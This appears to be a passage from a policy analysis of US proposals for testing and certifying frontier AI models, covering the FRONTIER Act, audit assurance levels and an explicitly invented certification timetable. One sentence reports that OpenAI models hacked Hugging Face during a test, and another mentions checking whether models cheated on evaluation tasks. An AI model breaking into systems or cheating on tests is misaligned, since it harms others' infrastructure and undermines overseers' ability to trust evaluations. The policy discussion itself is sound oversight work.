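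The order sets no penalty for a bad result. Officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the signed text rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. That clause limits the agencies, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

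The administration argues for a voluntary scheme on the grounds that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. Voluntary review also lets testers find and fix problems with a test before a failed result prevents a sale, an advantage the Wi-Fi Alliance used in its optional periods. It can also start quickly. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in August, about two months after the order.

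But the White House had still not made the framework public in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The following month, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether developers could share models with foreign governments. He called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

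The order does not address what happens to a developer that refuses, so it is unclear whether that description is fair. A company that hopes for government contracts may not feel free to decline.

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the rules on coverage, timing and confidentiality, which a small developer needs to know to plan a release. The Wi-Fi Alliance told manufacturers what its certification mark required and when.

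### Hassabis's two phases

Hassabis would model his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under federal supervision. The proposed body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The AI industry would probably provide most of its funding.

The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class" and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret. The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, including models with downloadable weights. Less capable models would be exempt.

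In the first phase, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. In the second, a frontier model would have to pass certification before its developer could deploy it in the US.

The Wi-Fi Alliance also started each security programme with an optional period of 5 to 24 months. For more than half of each period, manufacturers could find out when it would end. Hassabis gives no date for formal requirements, but writes that they "could quickly follow" once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust".

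He also does not say who would have the authority to declare the tests proven. The Wi-Fi Alliance could judge its own tests and change the terms of its own mark, but a ban on releasing untested models would almost certainly need a statute. If the standards body decided, it would be judging its own tests while funded by the companies waiting for the result. If Congress decided, it would have to settle a technical dispute each time someone challenged the evidence.

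Developers could also delay the second phase by sharing few models in the first. The Wi-Fi Alliance's first plan for requiring WPA3, which set no date, had the same weakness.

Even with full cooperation, proving that the certification body's test works could take years. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and one model in 20 has a serious fault. The body would see about one faulty model a year. If it caught all three faulty models in the first three years, the result would still be consistent with a test that misses up to 63% of faulty models, at 95% confidence (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Evaluators could get evidence much faster by planting faults in test models and checking how many the body finds.

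Hassabis's plan would be much stronger if the law named a decision-maker that neither writes the tests nor depends on developers for money. The law should also require that decision-maker to publish its verdict and reasons by a set date. Developers would then know when to expect an answer, even if the answer was that the tests needed more work.

### Amodei's power to block

Amodei published his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, eight days after the executive order. In it he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists four areas for testing: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. According to a summary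 from Fudan University, the testing requirement would apply to models above a compute threshold.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks (quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) calls the proposal far more aggressive than most.

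OpenAI had published a different proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's scheme cannot block a release. The institute adds that most of what the scheme needs, including threshold definitions and organisations to do the assessments, does not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

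If regulators cannot block a release, a developer under commercial pressure can release a model that has just failed its tests. But giving them that power makes a flawed test more damaging, because it can keep a safe model off the market. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of engineering standards, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed pass mark. It would make sense to block releases at first only for the most severe dangers, where releasing an unsafe model would do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

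### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 after working on an earlier draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It came out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

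The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, divides developers into three tiers. Each tier after the first also has the duties of the one before it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
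| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verification organization for ongoing assessment |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The licensed evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's risk management are good enough. The evaluator can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine models that the company uses only internally.

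#### The deadlines

- **180 days after enactment:** The Commerce Department must issue rules on safety frameworks, on licensing evaluators and on which changes to a model count as substantial.
- **One year after enactment:** Large developers must have published a framework, hired an auditor and registered.
- **One year after Commerce first licenses an evaluator with capacity to take a client:** Very large developers must have hired a licensed evaluator.
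- **At least every six months after that:** The evaluator must report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

A company that grows into a higher tier later gets at least 90 days to comply.

If Commerce used all of its 180 days and licensed an evaluator immediately afterwards, very large developers would have to hire one about 18 months after enactment. Tying the duty to the first licence avoids the EU's mistake of starting a duty before anyone can carry out the assessments. But Commerce has a deadline only for writing the licensing rules, not for granting the first licence, so an administration that disliked the scheme could postpone it indefinitely by approving nobody.

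A single evaluator is also enough to start the one-year clock for every very large developer, even if that evaluator has room for only one client. The bill has no exception for a company that cannot find an evaluator. Congress's audit office would report each year on how many evaluators exist and how much work they can take on, but its findings would not change the deadline. A better trigger would require licensed evaluators to have enough capacity for all the developers in the tier, with a fallback date in case they never do.

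#### What happens after a bad assessment

The evaluator judges whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill sets no maximum probability for such an incident. Two competent evaluators could agree on a model's risk and still reach opposite verdicts because one expected greater benefits.

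When an evaluator finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator has another seven to judge it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send Commerce a summary and publish a redacted copy. The developer faces fines of up to $1 million per violation per day if, for example, it refuses access or hides a report. But the evaluator cannot stop a release, and Commerce has yet to write the rules that would determine whether the developer must carry out the recommended corrections.

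Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and only for an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. This suspension power is narrower than the one in Amodei's proposal, because a model could pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can show to be imminent.

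Evaluators would risk losing their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer and been ignored. But they would be almost immune from lawsuits, because someone injured by a model could sue its evaluator only for wilful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. This immunity should persuade more evaluators to enter the market, but it would make the Commerce Department nearly the only check on careless ones.

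#### Gaps in the July text

A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing could therefore build a dangerous model without being subject to the framework, audit and registration duties, unless it belonged to a bigger company.

The Commerce Department may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. If developers needed only a quarter as much computing each year to reach the same capability, in two years they could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 6 × 10²⁴, and the bill would not cover the new model.

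The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names state laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, but the July bill sets no end date for the ban. Because the bill does not delay the ban until all the federal duties have begun, states could lose the power to enforce their requirements on the day it became law, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and large developers would have a year to hire their first auditor.

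The deadlines above come from the July bill, whose text may change. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

Other legislators have responded to an incident in July, when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The Hugging Face break-in is a strong argument for covering internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does, because a certificate required only at release would have come too late to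 prevent it.

### How thorough an audit should be

A law can require an audit without specifying how thorough it must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost estimates are very rough, and its readiness dates for the upper three levels assume new investment.

| Level | What auditors examine | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
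|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, mostly from outside, with some company documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
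| AAL-4 | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but the auditor would have taken much of the company's information on trust. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can detect sloppiness and selective reporting, but a determined company could still hide a whole model from them. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 should work even against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat.

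Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have to approve its standards. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so may benefit from a larger market for audits. Brundage and colleagues are still unusually frank about what each level misses.

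The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators at least AAL-2 access, but it does not specify a level. It should require each report to state its level. Otherwise, the public could mistake a three-week test for a year of close inspection, much as shoppers could not tell which version of the WPA3 tests a router had passed. Levels would also let a law require AAL-1 first and AAL-2 from a later date.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The July bill requires companies to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not clearly require them to record safety decisions as they make them. An evaluator might therefore have to rely on managers' memories of a release.

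### Who should write the standards

Senator Ted Cruz has backed voluntary standards in telecom security, a neighbouring field. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, linked to Cruz and Senator Mark Warner, that would set best practices for phone companies and create independent certification. The bill followed a Chinese hacking campaign and a federal regulator's decision to roll back the safeguards it had adopted in response. Companies may accept a voluntary standard sooner than a mandatory one, and standard-setters can update it without new legislation, but it offers no protection against companies that don't adopt it.

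Others in Congress want the federal government to do more. In September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a campaign for quick AI legislation. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The best argument for government-set standards is that how much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and a federal agency, unlike a company or private certifier, has to answer to elected officials for it.

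Critics of both approaches fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Leading AI developers could support strict testing partly because smaller rivals cannot afford it.

Audit costs alone are unlikely to shut out many rivals under the FRONTIER Act. A $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to the AI spending of a company at the bottom of the large tier, which averages at least $333 million a year. It would add 10% to the costs of a start-up spending $10 million a year, but the bill exempts such a company from audits.

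The content of a standard could do more damage. Ball notes that developers often cannot monitor how people use downloadable models. A rule requiring every developer to monitor use would therefore exclude most of these models without mentioning them. Such a rule might be justified for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but for a less dangerous one it would mainly protect companies that sell hosted services. Whoever writes the standard should have to name the danger each requirement reduces and accept other methods that reduce it equally well.

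Hassabis's proposed body would be especially open to industry capture at first, because the leading developers would supply most of its funding and help design its tests. Its independent board members and later use of secret tests would reduce this risk. The FRONTIER Act offers more protection in principle, since Commerce would have to consult the public on its rules and evaluators would have to prove their independence from the industry.

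Very few companies are likely to reach the bill's top tier, and each would choose its own evaluator. An evaluator with only two clients could lose half its income by giving one of them a bad report. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the evaluator. Congress could apply that rule from the start by charging very large developers a fee and letting Commerce assign and pay the evaluators.

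## A worked timetable for AI certification

None of the US proposals sets every date that a certification scheme needs, from the publication of the first tests to the day evaluators stop using them. The invented timetable below does so for two products, a hosted frontier model and a recruitment tool that ranks CVs. The example begins with how fast AI is changing, because the intervals depend partly on that.

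### How far AI moves during a certification interval

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. It gives models a large set of tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth over any interval is then

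growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth | Growth at the older, slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA optional period | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| AI Act postponement for Annex III | 16 | 4.4 | 22 times | 5.6 times |
| WPA2 optional period | 18 | 5 | 32 times | 7 times |
| WPA3 optional period | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times | 13 times |

The last column uses the doubling time of 196.5 days that METR (2026) calculated in January from models going back to 2019. Even at that pace, an AI regulator that copied the WPA3 timetable would be testing models with 13 times the time horizon of those on sale when the tests came out.

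Over long intervals, small errors in the doubling time produce large errors in projected growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If a doubling time of 3.6 months is off by up to 10% in either direction, growth over 24 months could be anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold.

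Forecasts of particular capabilities are even less reliable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, close to her January forecast. A regulator would do better to set intervals in months and review them than to tie a deadline to a predicted capability.

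### What a longer time horizon means for risk

A model with 32 times the time horizon is not 32 times as dangerous, and equal multiples of time horizon are not even equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

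The tasks are also tidier than most work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

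Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates of AI time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The measure is therefore most useful for assessing dangers that involve tasks like those tested, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It is almost no help in judging whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants fairly, because a model can learn to write much longer programs without getting better or worse at ranking CVs. It also covers only what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

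A test can become outdated quickly. METR introduced a larger set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Designing a replacement still takes skilled people. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The newest models were improving, though, and METR rated them "borderline above the bar".

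### The example timetable

Month 0 is the day when the final tests are public and companies can start using them.

| Stage | Hosted frontier model | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| First tests published, optional period begins | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Decision on whether the mandatory date stands | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| Mandatory date for new products | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| Second version of the tests published | Month 9 | Month 30 |
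| Mandatory date for products already in service | Month 9 | Month 30 |
| First version of the tests withdrawn | Month 12 | Month 42 |

An outside evaluator certifies the frontier model, and the certificate lasts six months at most. The provider of the recruitment tool assesses its own product, as under the AI Act, but has to repeat the assessment every year. The regulator checks a sample. When the first version of the tests is withdrawn, any certificate that depends on it ends too.

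#### Why the frontier model gets six months

At the current pace, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so the first models that must pass the tests will still be fairly similar to those evaluators had in mind when they wrote the tests. Six months is also one month more than manufacturers had with WPA. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and most of them release new ones often enough to have one to submit during the optional period.

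The testing itself can fit into that time. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. In theory these take a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. A certificate would need more than this one measurement. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks to a few months.

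Models already in service get three more months, mainly to spread the work. Suppose ten developers each have three models in service and release another every three months. Between months 6 and 9, evaluators would have to assess up to 30 existing models and ten new ones. If each assessment takes a team six weeks, a team can finish two in three months, so the scheme needs 20 teams. Developers would probably retire some old models rather than have them assessed. If they retired half, 13 teams would be enough.

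The later date for existing models gives developers a reason to launch just before month 6, but they would gain only three months. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems, by contrast, is mostly open-ended.

Evaluators withdraw the first tests by month 12 at the latest, and may have to replace parts of them sooner. At the current pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If the best models can now do 27-hour tasks, a test of their limits a year later would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Such tasks are expensive to write, and timing people on them is even more expensive.

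A test for one fixed danger stays useful longer. A test of whether a model can break into a certain kind of network is still informative when every new model can do so. Evaluators would then spend their time on the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping an attacker.

#### Why the recruitment tool gets 18 months

A recruitment provider often has to gather new evidence before it can assess its tool. A provider whose customers hire graduates every autumn gets one full set of results a year, and any 18-month period includes at least one complete autumn. Many providers are also small firms that have never written this kind of documentation.

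Waiting is less risky here than with a frontier model, because the harm from an unfair ranking does not grow as AI becomes able to complete longer programming tasks. But for a year and a half, providers could launch tools that nobody has tested against the new standard.

The provider may replace the language model inside its tool several times during the optional period. The tests should therefore examine the tool's rankings, so that the same tests can be used with any model. After the mandatory date, a provider that changed the model would repeat the affected tests before releasing the update.

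Tools already in service have until month 30, so employers on annual contracts can switch suppliers at renewal if their current one will not comply. The first tests can remain in use for 42 months because what counts as a fair ranking changes slowly. But providers could tune their tools to the sample CVs if these stayed the same for that long, so the regulator should supply new ones every year.

### Rules for moving a date

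A public body that neither writes the tests nor takes money from AI companies should decide whether to move a date. It should publish its decision and reasons. Companies could ask for short extensions for particular customers, but only this body could move the date for everyone.

It should accept three kinds of evidence:

- The final tests or standards are not available.
- Two evaluators using the tests have reached different results on the same system.
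- At the current rate, evaluators cannot finish the applications they expect before the deadline.

Companies should not be able to postpone the certification date just by saying they are not ready. Otherwise, the companies that prepared least would have the most influence over the date.

The body could extend the mandatory date for frontier models up to three times, by three months each time, and would decide on each extension three months before the current date. For recruitment tools, it could extend the date up to twice, by six months each time, and would decide 12 months before the current date. Later dates in the timetable would move by the same amount. These rules would prevent a last-minute postponement like the EU's in July 2026.

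After the last extension, the requirement would take effect even if there were no agreed tests. In that case, an evaluator would have to use its own published method. Only the legislature could delay the requirement further.

#### What applies in the meantime

An extension should postpone only the part of the duty that companies cannot yet carry out. The EU's postponement did not change the duties that already applied, as the law firm Steptoe points out, but it set no smaller duty for providers of recruitment tools in place of the one it postponed.

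From month 6 in the example, a frontier developer would have to give an outside evaluator access to each new model, even without an agreed pass mark. The developer would also have to publish the results with the number of attempts behind them. A poor result would not by itself block the release, but the regulator could still use its emergency powers.

A recruitment provider would have to run a quality management system from month 18, since a standard for that already exists. It would also have to tell customers and the regulator how often its tool shortlists men and women, and older and younger applicants. A large gap between groups would show the regulator where to look first, though these figures cannot prove that a tool is fair.

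### If the standard arrives a year late

Suppose the tests or standards expected in month 0 appear in month 12. When the full duty starts depends on which kind of rule the legislature chose.

| Rule | Frontier model | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Month 6, before the tests exist | Month 18, after 6 months with the standard |
| Date tied to readiness | Month 18, after 6 months with the tests | Month 30, after 18 months with the standard |
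| Fixed date with the extension rules above | Month 15, after 3 months with the tests | Month 24, after 12 months with the standard |

Under the extension rules, the body would move the frontier date in months 3, 6 and 9, and leave it unchanged in month 12 because the tests would be available by then. Three months is a short time to prepare, but developers would have been working with outside evaluators since month 6. The recruitment date would move only once. If the standard were two years late, a date tied to readiness would slip to month 42, while the extension rules would not let it move past month 30.

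A fixed date looks worst for frontier models, since the duty would begin six months before anyone could comply. For recruitment tools the date is tight, but a large provider could probably meet it.

Tying the date to readiness gives companies the most time but leaves them unsure when the deadline will fall. The law firm Cooley (2025) objected that the European Commission's 2025 proposal to do this for the AI Act had no clear test for whether the available support was adequate. If the EU's remaining standards came out in July 2027, a strict 18-month wait would also move the mandatory date for recruitment tools to January 2029, 13 months later than under present law.

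Industry groups disagreed about this while the European Parliament and Council were considering the proposal. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates linked to the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred fixed dates. Telecom companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The split makes sense because a large company can prepare without a standard more easily than a small one, and probably values a date it can plan around.

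The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. A decision to extend the timeline should also be based on an estimate of how many people the delay affects, such as job applicants whom uncertified tools will rank.

### Measuring whether the scheme works

Four measures would cover most of what can go wrong. The thresholds here are also invented, and a regulator should publish its own before month 0 so that nobody can choose more favorable ones later.

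| Measure | Sign of trouble for frontier models | Sign of trouble for recruitment tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use covered | Certified models handle less than 95% of requests to hosted frontier models in month 12 | Certified tools rank less than 90% of the applications that employers rank with AI in month 33 |
| Failures found after certification | More than 10% of certified models need suspension or urgent repair within six months | More than 10% of the tools in the regulator's sample have a serious fault |
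| Waiting time | Half of applicants wait more than six weeks for a decision | Half of sample checks take more than three months |
| Old versions still running | More than 5% of requests go to models without a current certificate one month after the first tests are withdrawn | More than 5% of applications go through such tools three months after the first tests are withdrawn |

**Share of use.** Counting certificates is easier than measuring use, but it can mislead. For example, the Wi-Fi Alliance's count of certified WPA2 products did not measure how many networks used WPA2. Developers of hosted models can count requests, and recruitment providers can count applications. Nobody can reliably count the use of downloaded models, so the regulator should publish a separate estimate for those and exclude it from the share-of-use percentage.

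**Failures after certification.** When there are few certificates, the failure rate depends heavily on chance. If 40 models have certificates and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the probability that four or more fail is about 14%. The regulator should therefore investigate the tests when failures reach the 10% threshold, without presuming that the scheme has failed. A count of zero may mean that nobody outside the scheme is looking, so the regulator should publish the number of outside researchers who tested certified models alongside the number of failures they found.

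Waiting time should run from the submission of a complete application to the decision, including any second review. Evaluators should also report the applications they turn away, because a scheme with too few evaluators could otherwise keep its reported waits short by turning applicants away. METR, which is not a certifier, warns that it lacks the capacity to measure every notable model, and in May 2026 it listed three recent ones without a result. Six weeks is about 40% of the current doubling time, and a much longer wait would push developers to submit unfinished models to hold a place in the queue.

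**Old versions.** The total should include versions that customers keep under an individual extension, because omitting them would hide the most likely problem. The trend matters as much as the level. If 4% of requests still go to uncertified models in both month 13 and month 16, customers have stopped switching to certified ones, and the regulator should find out who the remaining customers are before it grants any of them more time.
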